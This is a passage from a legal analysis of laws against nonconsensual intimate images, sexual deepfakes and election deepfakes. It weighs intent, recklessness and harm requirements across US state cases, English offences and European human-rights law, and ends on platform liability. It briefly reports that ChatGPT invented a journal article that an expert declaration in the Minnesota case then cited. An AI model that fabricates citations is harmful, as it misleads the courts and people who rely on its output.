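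Despite strong evidence of malice, VanBuren avoided trial because of doubts about privacy. The statute excluded images in which the person had no reasonable expectation of privacy. The woman was not in a relationship with Coon when she sent him the images, and the state had no evidence that he had promised to keep them private.

Bethany Austin's motive is harder to classify. She and her fiancé shared an iCloud account, so nude pictures that a neighbour sent him also appeared on her iPad. After they broke up, he told relatives and friends that she was crazy and no longer cooked or did chores. Austin replied with a letter giving her side and attached four of the pictures and some text messages. Illinois prosecutors charged her with a felony.

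The Illinois offence required no proof of motive or harm. Prosecutors had to prove that the accused intentionally shared the image, obtained it in circumstances in which a reasonable person would know it was private, and knew or should have known that the person in it had not consented. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to two in *The People of the State of Illinois v. Bethany Austin* (2019).

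Both sides had argued the case under strict scrutiny, but the majority applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that the offence depended on how someone obtained and shared an image rather than on what the image showed, and that the law regulated purely private matters. Justice Rita Garman dissented, arguing that the content plainly mattered because sharing an equally private picture of a fully clothed person would not be a crime. Her point is hard to answer, and no other court in this group relied on intermediate scrutiny.

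The majority also held that a motive requirement was unnecessary. It called the unauthorised sharing of a private sexual image "presumptively harmful", and said that an explicit requirement would not much narrow the law because a wrongful purpose was already "inherent in the act". Austin's case makes that doubtful. She shared the pictures to defend her reputation, and a jury might well have found that she had no wish to hurt her neighbour. If the act always involved a wrongful purpose, requiring the state to prove one would not make prosecution harder.

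Austin asked the US Supreme Court to hear her case, arguing that the law would have made her a criminal even if she had shown the pictures only to her mother, a therapist or a priest. The state replied that she could have asked for help without showing them. The Court declined to take the case in 2020.

### Minnesota, Texas and Indiana

Michael Casillas sent 44 people a video of his former girlfriend having sex with another man, the Star Tribune reported. A Minnesota court convicted him of a felony in a prosecution that began in 2017. The state's basic offence resembled the Illinois one. It required intentional sharing, and the accused had to know, or have reason to know, that the person did not consent and expected privacy. Intent to harass was not required, but it could make the offence a felony. The Illinois judges listed Minnesota among the states that require malice, apparently because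 of that felony provision.

The Minnesota Court of Appeals struck the law down because it did not require intent to harm and allowed conviction for negligence. The judges thought that no narrower reading could make it constitutional. Casillas repeated these points before the Minnesota Supreme Court in *State v Casillas* (2020), and added that the law did not require proof of harm. The court applied strict scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law. In an extract that Reason published, the judges conclude that "The harm largely speaks for itself" after listing victims' lost jobs and mental illness.

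The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a non-profit that helped to write several of these laws, had urged the court to go further, arguing in its brief that intent-to-harm requirements tend to create First Amendment problems. Among the cases it cited was *State v. Bishop* (2016), in which North Carolina's highest court struck down a cyberbullying law even though the law required intent to intimidate or torment a minor. That case shows that an intent requirement cannot save a badly drafted law, but it does not show that adding one makes a well-drafted law more vulnerable. The organisation's leaders, Mary Anne Franks and Danielle Citron, also wrote much of the scholarship that the Vermont and Illinois courts relied on to describe the harm.

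The original Texas statute punished anyone who intentionally disclosed a sexual image of an identifiable person without consent, if the person shown had expected it to stay private and was harmed by the disclosure. It did not require intent to harm. Jordan Jones challenged the charge against him under this law before trial, so the courts never established what he had done. A state appeals court struck the law down in 2018. According to Ribot (2019), *Revenge Porn and the First Amendment*, the court objected that the law ignored the sharer's intent and was not the least restrictive way to deal with the problem. The judges were worried about people far down the chain who forward a nude without knowing that its subject wanted it kept private.

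The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals reversed that decision in 2021. It read the statute to apply only if the accused knew that the person had not consented or was reckless about whether they had. This reading protects people who innocently forward material, does not require malice, and allowed the statute to survive strict scrutiny. By then the Texas legislature had already added an intent-to-harm requirement, which the court did not think necessary.

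In *State v. Katz* (2022), an Indiana case, a man had filmed his girlfriend performing a sex act and sent the video to someone else. The offence, a misdemeanour, required only that he distributed the image and knew, or reasonably should have known, that she did not consent. It covered images that the person depicted had given directly to the accused or that the accused had taken in that person's presence. The trial judge dismissed the charge on free-speech grounds, but the Indiana Supreme Court reinstated it. Applying strict scrutiny, the court held that the state had a compelling interest in preventing the harm and that the offence was narrow enough.

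| Statute, as the court considered it | Intent to harm required? | Harm element | Mental state about lack of consent | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont (2019) | Yes | Would harm a reasonable person | Knowledge | Strict | Upheld |
| Illinois (2019) | No | None | Knew or should have known | Intermediate | Upheld |
| Minnesota (2020) | No, for the basic offence | None, for the basic offence | Knew or should have known | Strict | Upheld |
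| Texas (2021) | No | Actual harm | Knowledge or recklessness | Strict | Upheld |
| Indiana (2022) | No | None | Knew or should have known | Strict | Upheld |

Four of the five statutes survived without requiring intent to harm, and three of those did not require harm either. Ribot had predicted that strict scrutiny might defeat such laws, and proposed that courts treat nonconsensual pornography as a category outside full First Amendment protection, as they treat child pornography. The Vermont and Illinois courts would not create a new category ahead of the US Supreme Court, but still upheld the laws. These rulings bind only courts in their own states, and the US Supreme Court has not decided the question.

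### *Counterman* and negligence

All five rulings came before *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which may have weakened the three that allow conviction of someone who merely should have known.

Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Some were banal, but others suggested that he was watching her or told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado prosecutors had to prove that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening, but not that Counterman realised this. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction, holding that the state must prove he was at least reckless about whether others would see his messages as threats of violence. The main reason was the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech because they fear a court's mistake or cannot afford a lawyer.

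There is a good case for extending the recklessness requirement to intimate images. Threats have no First Amendment protection, yet the Court required proof of recklessness before a state could punish them. The Vermont and Illinois courts held that intimate images fall within the First Amendment. It would be odd if a state could imprison someone for protected speech on proof of negligence but needed proof of recklessness for unprotected speech.

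One argument for a lower threshold is that the Court was concerned with people who misjudge how their words will sound. Sarcasm and song lyrics can look like threats, but hardly anyone fails to notice that a picture shows a naked person, and a sharer who is unsure about consent can ask. The rule would therefore protect less lawful speech than it does for threats. American law also sometimes accepts a lower standard where privacy or reputation is at stake. A private individual can win damages for defamation by proving negligence, though this is a weaker example because the defendant does not face prison. Federal wiretap law punishes people who disclose a recording they had reason to know was illegally intercepted.

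The argument for recklessness seems the better one, at least where the penalty is a felony conviction. Extending *Counterman* would replace "should have known" with "was aware of the risk", as the Texas court did, but it would not bring back intent to harm, as defenders of motive requirements might hope. The Court refused to require purpose or knowledge for threats because that would make dangerous people too hard to convict. The student in case A, who has never asked the classmate and has no reason to think she would agree, would almost certainly still be reckless about her consent. The change would instead help a man who sincerely but foolishly believes that a woman has agreed, whom English law would convict.

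*Counterman* may cause more trouble for a harm element. The Colorado statute required messages that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress and that actually caused the victim such distress. Prosecutors proved both, and the Supreme Court still vacated the conviction. If the same principle covers intimate images, a prosecutor relying on the words "causes harm" in the Take It Down Act could not substitute proof of the victim's suffering for proof of the accused's state of mind. A court would probably have to read a recklessness requirement into that part of the Act, either about consent or about the harm itself.

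### Why a fake is a different case

The state courts upheld these statutes largely as privacy laws. The Illinois judges compared the images to medical records and Social Security numbers, which the state may stop people from sharing because they reveal true personal information. A fake does not reveal such information. If a man pastes a colleague's face from her public work profile onto a generated body, the photograph was never private and the body is not hers. Even though VanBuren's victim had sent real nude photographs in a private message, the Vermont court would not let a jury decide whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

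Other parts of the courts' reasoning do apply to fakes. The Illinois judges described victims who lost jobs, received threats of assault and became depressed. The same can happen to a woman shown in a fake, particularly if viewers think it is real. A court could therefore uphold a deepfake law under strict scrutiny by focusing on harm, but would need another justification if it focused on disclosure. No widely reported appeal ruling from 2025 or 2026 has decided this for a law against sexual deepfakes of adults.

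Vermont's offence now covers realistic digitally altered images. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to sexual extortion* (2026), which amended the offence from 1 July 2026, prosecutors must still prove both an intent, such as to harm or harass, and a disclosure that would harm a reasonable person. A deepfake law with both requirements is probably the safest kind to defend in court, but it would not cover the joke in case A. The act also keeps the exception for images in a setting where the person had no reasonable expectation of privacy, and defence lawyers will presumably argue that this covers a fake made from a public photograph.

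Courts could justify a deepfake law in at least three other ways. One is that a fake is false, though falsehood alone is not enough. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a federal judge has rejected a California law on election deepfakes. But the state can punish some lies that injure people. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), a family sued *Life* magazine for falsely reporting that a play about a hostage-taking showed what had happened to them. The Supreme Court held that, on a matter of public interest, they had to prove that the magazine knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

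This standard would be easy to meet against the maker of a deepfake, who always knows that it is fake, but not against a friend who forwards it believing that it is real. Labels are a bigger problem, because a fake captioned "made with AI" deceives nobody. Florida's rule that a label is no defence would therefore be hard to justify under a law that rests on falsehood.

A court could instead rely on a person's right to control their likeness. American law has long allowed people to sue over some unauthorised uses of their image. The Vermont opinion on Justia quotes an 1890 article on privacy by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who complained about portrayals of a woman "colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination", which is close to a description of a sexual deepfake. But they mainly had lawsuits in mind as the remedy. A general crime of using someone's likeness without permission would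 also cover caricatures and films about real people, so a legislature would have to limit it to realistic sexual images.

Cases about children offer some precedent for this approach. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied strict scrutiny and upheld the conviction of a man who had put a real girl's face into a sexual picture of adults. The court based its decision on the harm to the girl, although nobody had abused her to make the picture. Courts give special weight to protecting children, so the same argument would be weaker for an adult.

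A court could treat some fakes as obscene, and obscenity has no First Amendment protection. But the test is narrow. A work must appeal to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Nudification tools mostly produce pictures of a naked person standing still, which usually do not qualify. The Vermont court also noted that obscenity law protects people from seeing offensive material and has little to do with the person in the picture. Obscenity law is a poor basis for a consent-based offence because consent is irrelevant to it.

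### Private possession and *Anderegg*

Relying on obscenity law has another drawback, which matters for the man in case B. Federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin after he used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children who did not exist. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reports that Instagram's owner, Meta, flagged a picture he had sent to a minor, which led investigators to his devices. The Independent reports that they found more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them abuse material.

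Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending one to a minor. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal (Illinois State Bar Association, *U.S. v. Anderegg*, 2026). The judges relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and on *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography because making it involved no real child. Two of the three judges suggested that the Supreme Court might reconsider its precedent in this area, according to the Institute for Justice. The appeal did not affect the other three charges.

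The ruling is narrower than headlines suggest. A summary by the child-protection group PACT, *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026), describes it as limited to possession at home of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that does not depict a particular child. The law treats receiving obscene images from someone else differently. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, holding that it did not matter whether the children were real.

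If a state charged the man in case B with keeping an obscene fake of his colleague, he would cite *Anderegg*. The state would reply that the picture depicts a real woman. That reply works if the law protects her likeness, but it is weak if the law treats the picture as obscene, because her identity is then irrelevant. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed a ban on possessing child pornography at home, but mainly to protect the children whom the trade exploits, and a fake of an adult can be made without any such trade.

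*Anderegg* does not settle whether a state can punish someone for making a sexual fake, because the appeal concerned only possession. A law like Florida's, which punishes generating such a fake even if nobody else sees it, is therefore more open to challenge than a law against sharing one.

### The European balance

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it for listed purposes, including protecting the reputation or rights of others. A restriction must have a clear basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society", which means it must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate. When speech affects someone's private life, which Article 8 protects, courts weigh the two rights against each other. They consider whether the speech contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is, how the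 publication affected them and how severe the penalty was.

A sexual fake of a private person has almost no value as expression under Article 10 to weigh against that person's Article 8 rights, whatever its maker's motive. Article 8 also protects more than secrets. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation where a clinic let a commercial photographer take pictures of a newborn baby without the parents' consent, even though the pictures were never published. This reasoning could support an offence of making a fake as well as sharing one.

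States may even have a duty to act. In *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had breached Article 8 by failing to protect a woman from online abuse that included fake profiles and the publication of her intimate photographs. A defendant in England could still argue that a prison sentence for a thoughtless joke is disproportionate, but this would usually be an argument for a lighter sentence, whereas an American defendant with a good First Amendment argument can get the whole statute struck down.

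## Election fakes, hoaxes and satire

The American courts that upheld intimate image laws did so to protect the person in the picture. Laws against election fakes mainly protect the audience, and the subject's consent is a poor guide to whether a fake deceives anyone. Few candidates would agree to a parody of themselves, so a consent rule would ban most satirical fakes of candidates. A candidate can also agree to a fake that misleads voters. In 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, used a clone of his own voice to call residents in Mandarin, a language he does not speak.

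Legislatures have therefore used other thresholds. Typically the fake must be realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, it must threaten some harm to a candidate or a vote, and the person who spread it must have known or ignored certain facts. Since 2024, federal judges have blocked at least parts of such laws in California, Hawaii and Montana.

### The parts of Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, barred people from recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote. It applied from February of each election year until the general election, about nine months. The text appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In Case C, a comedian publishes an unlabelled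 parody advertisement in a candidate's cloned voice.

| Part | What the state had to show | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | The item identifies a candidate or ballot issue and takes a side | Probably, since the parody mocks the candidate |
| False depiction | It shows someone saying or doing something they did not | Yes |
| Reasonable viewer | It would make a reasonable viewer or listener believe the depiction | Depends on how absurd the script is |
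| Technique | AI or other "digital technology" created it | Yes |
| Mental element and risk of harm | The person recklessly disregarded the risk to the candidate or to voting behaviour | Probably, if the comedian knew that some listeners would miss the joke |
| Disclaimer | It lacks the required notice | Yes |

An item that met the first four parts was "materially deceptive". Nobody had to be deceived and no candidate had to lose a vote, because a risk was enough. One of the listed risks, changing voting behaviour, excluded hardly anything. Every campaign advertisement is meant to change how people vote, so anyone who posts one deliberately disregards that risk.

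A video had to show the disclaimer throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. The comedian's audio would have needed a spoken disclaimer at the beginning and the end, and a citation to the originals if it was made from existing recordings.

A first violation was a petty misdemeanour. The person depicted could sue for damages, as could any organisation representing voters likely to be deceived. The state's lawyers conceded in court that the Act covered a direct message that only one person saw.

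### *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*

Two plaintiffs challenged Act 191 before anyone had enforced it against them. One was The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site with more than 20 million monthly visitors, about 10,000 of them in Hawaii. The other was Dawn O'Brien, who had some 7,500 followers on Facebook and wanted to post AI-generated pictures of the governor, Josh Green, holding signs such as "Free speech is cancelled". She said she would stay silent rather than add a disclaimer or risk a penalty.

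The state replied that the Act did not cover satire, because a reasonable viewer does not believe satire. But the Act did not exempt satire, and people had mistaken the Bee's stories for real news often enough that fact-checkers had examined them. The judge also noted that O'Brien's pictures would look remarkably like Green.

Because the Act singled out speech about candidates and ballot issues, the judge applied strict scrutiny. The state had a compelling interest in honest elections, but it had not shown that narrower measures would fail. The judge named several:

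- counter-speech, including crowd-sourced fact-checking;
- campaigns to teach people how to spot deceptive political content; and
- existing law, including defamation and a state offence of spreading false information about when, where or how to vote.

The exemptions counted against the Act, since broadcasters and most online services escaped rules that applied to O'Brien. The disclaimer did not help either, because it would have forced satirists to change their message. The judge thought the mental element, which might have been expected to narrow the Act, made it vaguer, because speakers had to guess how risky a post was and officials could later disagree for political reasons.

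The last point is not wholly convincing. Criminal courts routinely decide whether someone ignored a risk of injury, because people broadly agree on what an injury is. Voters do not agree on what harms a candidate, so the vagueness came from the harm element rather than the recklessness standard attached to it.

The order came on 30 January 2026, the last working day before the restrictions were due to resume. It permanently bars the state from enforcing Act 191.

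### *Kohls v. Bonta*

California's AB 2839 had a more demanding mental element and still failed in court. The law let people sue over election fakes and carried no prison sentence. It required that the defendant knowingly distributed the fake with malice, defined as knowing the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The fake also had to be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election.

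Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", sued on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law. In July 2024 Kohls had published a mock campaign video, labelled as parody, in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Newsom denounced the video on X soon afterwards and endorsed laws against such content, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

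In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (29 August 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny and found three main faults.

AB 2839 punished only fakes that were likely to hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. A fake that made a candidate look heroic was lawful, even if it fooled many voters. American courts treat this kind of viewpoint discrimination as especially suspect. A harm element can help an intimate image statute survive a constitutional challenge, as it did in Vermont, but it makes an election law harder to defend because political criticism is meant to harm a candidate's prospects.

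The law also let any recipient of a fake sue and required only that harm be likely. Defamation law, by comparison, compensates people whose reputations have suffered. The judge feared malicious lawsuits that would scare people out of lawful speech.

Satire was exempt only if it carried a notice saying it had been manipulated for satire or parody. The notice had to be so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos. The judge concluded that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke", a line the Hawaii judge later quoted. When California offered to drop the size requirement, the California judge answered that the law would then require labels on jokes but not on non-humorous fakes meant to deceive.

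The state was unsure how far the law reached. In 2024 its lawyers said that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for a real one, but at the hearing a year later they would not say whether the law covered the video.

The judge suggested narrower versions. California could punish only lies that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or only false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. It could let only candidates who were harmed sue. It could also fund education about AI and rely on fact-checking tools such as Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts.

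The order protects only the named plaintiffs, so AB 2839 remains on the statute book. California appealed in September 2025, but the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes only arguments about a companion law, AB 2655, which imposed duties on platforms.

### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's election-deepfake law is still in force because no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. The 2023 version made it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the depicted person's consent, and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A later amendment changed the time window and required convicted candidates to forfeit the nomination or office.

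The sources differ on what the accused must know. In the 2023 text, it was enough that the person "reasonably should know" the item was a deepfake. Fortune describes the law as requiring knowledge or reckless disregard, which would protect more people who share a fake by mistake.

Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for it. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against them on 9 February 2026, in an opinion quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court held that the law did not cover Kohls's videos, because he labelled them as parody and a reasonable person would not take them as fact. He therefore had no standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue.

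Franson did have standing because she had shared Elon Musk's unlabeled repost of the Harris video, and the law arguably covered that. But she had waited 16 months to sue, so the court refused to suspend the law while her case continued. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the Eighth Circuit then denied a rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar one brought by X Corp.

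In December 2025 a judge ruled that X Corp. lacked standing to claim that a federal law shielding platforms overrides the Minnesota law. The ruling left the company's First Amendment claim undecided, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, and FindLaw reported that this claim was paused. X Corp. has since amended its complaint. According to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, the state's attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss the amended complaint, arguing that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution.

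Minnesota has benefited from reading its law narrowly. In Hawaii, by contrast, the judge accepted the plaintiffs' broader reading of Act 191, because a challenger in the Ninth Circuit needs only an arguable interpretation to get into court.

Montana's 2025 law came closest to requiring an intent to deceive. It defined a deepfake partly by its maker's intent to injure the reputation of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". It exempted satire and parody even without a label, and covered only people acting in an "official election capacity", a term it did not define. But a person distributing the item could violate the law merely by being negligent about what it was, according to Monforton and Schulman (2026), *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, written for the law's opponents.

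The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute represented Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and his political committee. They had mailed voters flyers that used AI to put pronoun badges and pride flags on candidates. One flyer attacked a vote for a fuel tax by showing a candidate holding a petrol pump priced at an "Arm" and a "Leg". Three candidates complained, and the state's election regulator opened investigations. The regulator later conceded that the flyers were protected satire, according to the institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, published on the day of the hearing.

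Judge Susan Watters still blocked Montana from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs in September 2026 (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). She found that it discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The order is preliminary, and the state may enforce the law against everyone else.

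### Knowing that it is false and meaning to deceive

Actual malice, the defamation standard for public figures, is easily confused with intent to deceive. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, while intent to deceive means wanting the audience to believe the falsehood. A novelist and the comedian in case C both know that what they present is false, but they don't want the audience to believe it.

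Actual malice works in defamation because defamation law covers statements of fact. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court threw out damages that a jury had awarded to the preacher Jerry Falwell over a mock advertisement in which he described drunken incest, which no reasonable reader would have taken as fact. A deepfake law that uses actual malice without requiring a statement of fact protects people who innocently pass a fake on but almost nobody who makes one, because makers know their work is fake.

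| Law | Is the comedian liable? | If the law also required intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Probably, if a reasonable listener would believe the advertisement | No |
| California, AB 2839 | Probably, because the cloned voice sounds authentic and there is no notice | No |
| Minnesota | Possibly, if the advertisement is realistic and aims to influence the election | No |
| Montana | No, because satire is exempt | No change |

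An intent-to-deceive element would have protected the comedian in principle. A prosecutor could still argue that leaving off the label shows an intent to deceive, and the comedian might need a lawyer to answer that. The flyers in Montana led to investigations even though the law exempted satire.

An intent requirement would probably not have saved the statutes. California argued that AB 2839 targeted falsehoods meant to deceive and manipulate voters. The judge replied that this intent was not enough, because *Alvarez*, the Supreme Court's case on lies about military medals, protects even knowing falsehoods unless they do some further harm. Montana offers weaker support for the same conclusion, because an intent to injure a candidate's reputation may have been enough for liability there. Judges seem more likely to accept a law that combines intent with a specific harm, such as tricking people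 out of voting.

### The case for acting before a vote

Supporters of these laws can argue that rebuttals and lawsuits may come too late to protect an election. If a convincing fake of a candidate confessing to a crime appears on the Sunday before a Tuesday election, the candidate has a day to rebut it. A defamation suit might succeed two years later, but it would not lead to a new election. Some voters will see the fake but never the correction. Others will stop trusting real recordings, which makes it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine ones.

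Hawaii's expert argued that political deepfakes are realistic and "sticky", and spread too quickly for counter-speech to work. The Harris video illustrates the problem with labels. Kohls labelled it, but Musk shared it without saying that it was a parody, and according to the evidence in Minnesota, people had reposted it more than 240,000 times.

The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii replied that deepfakes are not a special case, because written lies are also convincing, persistent and quick to spread. The expert also cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checks reduced the spread of misinformation. Those studies do not fully address fakes released just before an election, since a correction that halves the spread over a week may do little in a day.

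A better reply is that the law is also slow. A trial comes months after the vote, so a statute can protect that election only by deterring people in advance or through an emergency court order, which requires a judge to decide overnight what voters may hear. Deterrence works best on people who can be identified and found, such as O'Brien and Bartel, and badly on an anonymous account abroad. If the worry is the last few days before the vote, nine months is a long time to restrict everyone.

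It is also fair to criticise the judges, because a court deciding a case without a trial is not supposed to weigh competing evidence, and the experts in Hawaii plainly disagreed about counter-speech. The ruling makes more sense as one about the burden of proof, since the state had to show that the alternatives would fail. Its own expert accepted that better media literacy helps people recognise deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would take more resources than a ban.

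Minnesota damaged its own case that free speech could not counteract deepfakes. It filed two expert declarations on the point, but one, by the communication scholar Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge struck out that declaration.

The best remaining option for supporters of laws against election fakes is probably a short, general labelling rule that covers both serious and comic fakes. People could still say anything, but the label would be compelled speech, to which both the California and Hawaii judges applied strict scrutiny.

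### Section 179 and hoaxes

English law on false messages sets a much higher threshold. Under section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023, in force since January 2024, prosecutors must prove that:

- the accused sent a message conveying information that they knew to be false;
- they intended it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience; and
- they had no reasonable excuse for sending it.

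The offence carries a maximum sentence of six months in prison, and recognised news publishers are exempt. It applies whether or not AI was involved, and nobody has to believe the message or suffer harm. The comedian in case C is plainly not guilty, because making a candidate look foolish in front of voters is not an attempt to injure the audience.

The first cases followed the riots of August 2024. Dimitrie Stoica, 25, falsely claimed in a TikTok livestream from Derby that far-right rioters were chasing him. He pleaded guilty and received three months in prison, so no court had to decide what he had intended. Police also arrested a Cheshire businesswoman, partly on suspicion of this offence, after she posted a false name for the man who had killed three girls in Southport. Her post included the words "if this is true". Police dropped the case for lack of evidence, which is unsurprising because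 the prosecution would have had to prove that she knew the name was wrong.

No widely reported prosecution under section 179 has involved a deepfake, and many hoaxes would fall outside it. In December 2025 trains stopped running over a bridge in Lancaster after a picture, apparently made with AI, seemed to show earthquake damage. If the maker only wanted to amuse people or attract attention, there was no intent to harm. Delays and inspection costs are not psychological or physical harm either, so prosecutors would have to use another offence.

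### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The California legislature cited this kind of fake when it passed AB 2839, and the call resembled the interference with voting that the judge thought a narrower law could punish.

New Hampshire already had such a law. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls, and the state charged him with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate. For the felony, prosecutors had to prove that he knowingly used deception to try to deter people from voting. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers also argued that the suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, and that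 Biden was not a declared candidate in it.

In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Jurors do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether they believed his account of his motive or accepted the arguments about the primary's status. If they believed him, he was acquitted for lack of intent even though he had sent voters the kind of message the law was written to stop. If they decided the case on that other issue, a lower intent threshold would have made no difference.

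The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, had already fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID so that the calls appeared to come from a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Federal law forbids falsifying caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value. The regulator therefore also had to find bad intent, but it did not have to prove its case to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt or decide what kind of election the primary was.

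### Why fraud is easier

Fraud law covers deepfakes without special provisions. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, prosecutors must prove that the accused dishonestly made a representation, knowing that it was or might be untrue or misleading, and intending to gain by it or cause someone a loss. Using a cloned voice to request a bank transfer is a false representation in the same way as using a forged letter.

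Intent is seldom hard to prove in deepfake fraud, because the request for money reveals it. In early 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call on which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. Whoever made that call could not plausibly claim it was a joke or a warning about AI. The accounts that received the money are further evidence of intent, and a faked speech leaves no comparable evidence.

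The California judge reasoned that AB 2839 differs from fraud because fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered an injury. That is true of a civil claim, but the English offence requires neither reliance nor injury. Its main limits are dishonesty and the intended gain or loss. These requirements exclude comedians, even those who earn advertising money from a parody, because nobody pays as a result of being fooled.

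Free-speech objections also have little force here, because the main opinion in *Alvarez* accepted that the state may punish lies told to obtain money. Police still have to find the caller, who may be in another country and using someone else's bank account.

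## When a platform becomes liable

The person who made a fake may be anonymous or abroad, but the platform that carries it can usually be found and can pay damages. It can also take the fake down. Because a platform seldom knows who is in a picture or whether that person agreed to it, lawmakers have to decide how much it must know or do before it becomes liable.

Suppose a stranger posts a fake nude of a woman on a large social network. The table lists four possible rules for when the network becomes liable, from the most lenient to the strictest.

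| Trigger | When the network is liable | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never, for what its users post | Section 230 (US) |
| Knowledge | It knew about the fake and left it up | Digital Services Act (EU) |
| Notice | It received a valid report and missed the deadline | Take It Down Act (US) |
| Failure to take proportionate steps | Its systems were inadequate, even if nobody reported the fake | Online Safety Act (UK) |

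A knowledge rule depends on the company's state of mind, so a company can benefit from not looking for abuse. A notice rule removes that advantage because a report sets a deadline to act, whatever the staff believe. A duty to take proportionate steps applies before any report, but a company with good systems does not breach it just because one fake got through.

### Section 230 and AB 2655

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website or app as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a company keeps this protection even after it receives a complaint. Someone had posted hoax advertisements with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on AOL. Zeran complained repeatedly, but he could not sue the company for being slow to act. The woman in the fake nude would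 generally face the same obstacle if she sued the network under state law for defamation or invasion of privacy.

The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and it applies only to information that came from someone else.

On 5 August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655, the companion to California's law on election deepfakes, under Section 230. The law would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election. X and the other plaintiffs argued that this treated platforms as publishers of their users' posts, according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). Mendez agreed and did not decide their free-speech claim. Requiring platforms to act only after a report did not save the law, because Section 230 has no exception for reports. A state that copied the federal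 removal duty for sexual fakes would probably face the same objection.

X's similar argument against Minnesota's election-deepfake law failed for lack of standing. According to FindLaw's reading, users can be charged under that law but the platform cannot, so X faced no liability for Section 230 to protect it from.

### The 48-hour duty in the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act creates criminal offences and has required platforms to remove reported intimate images since 19 May 2026. The Act does not amend Section 230, but courts would normally give priority to the later and more specific federal law.

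The duty falls on services that are open to the public and mainly carry what users post, and on those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. U.S. Congress excluded broadband and email providers, and most sites that choose their own content and offer comments as an extra. Only the person depicted, or someone with authority to act for them, can make a request. It must be in writing and include:

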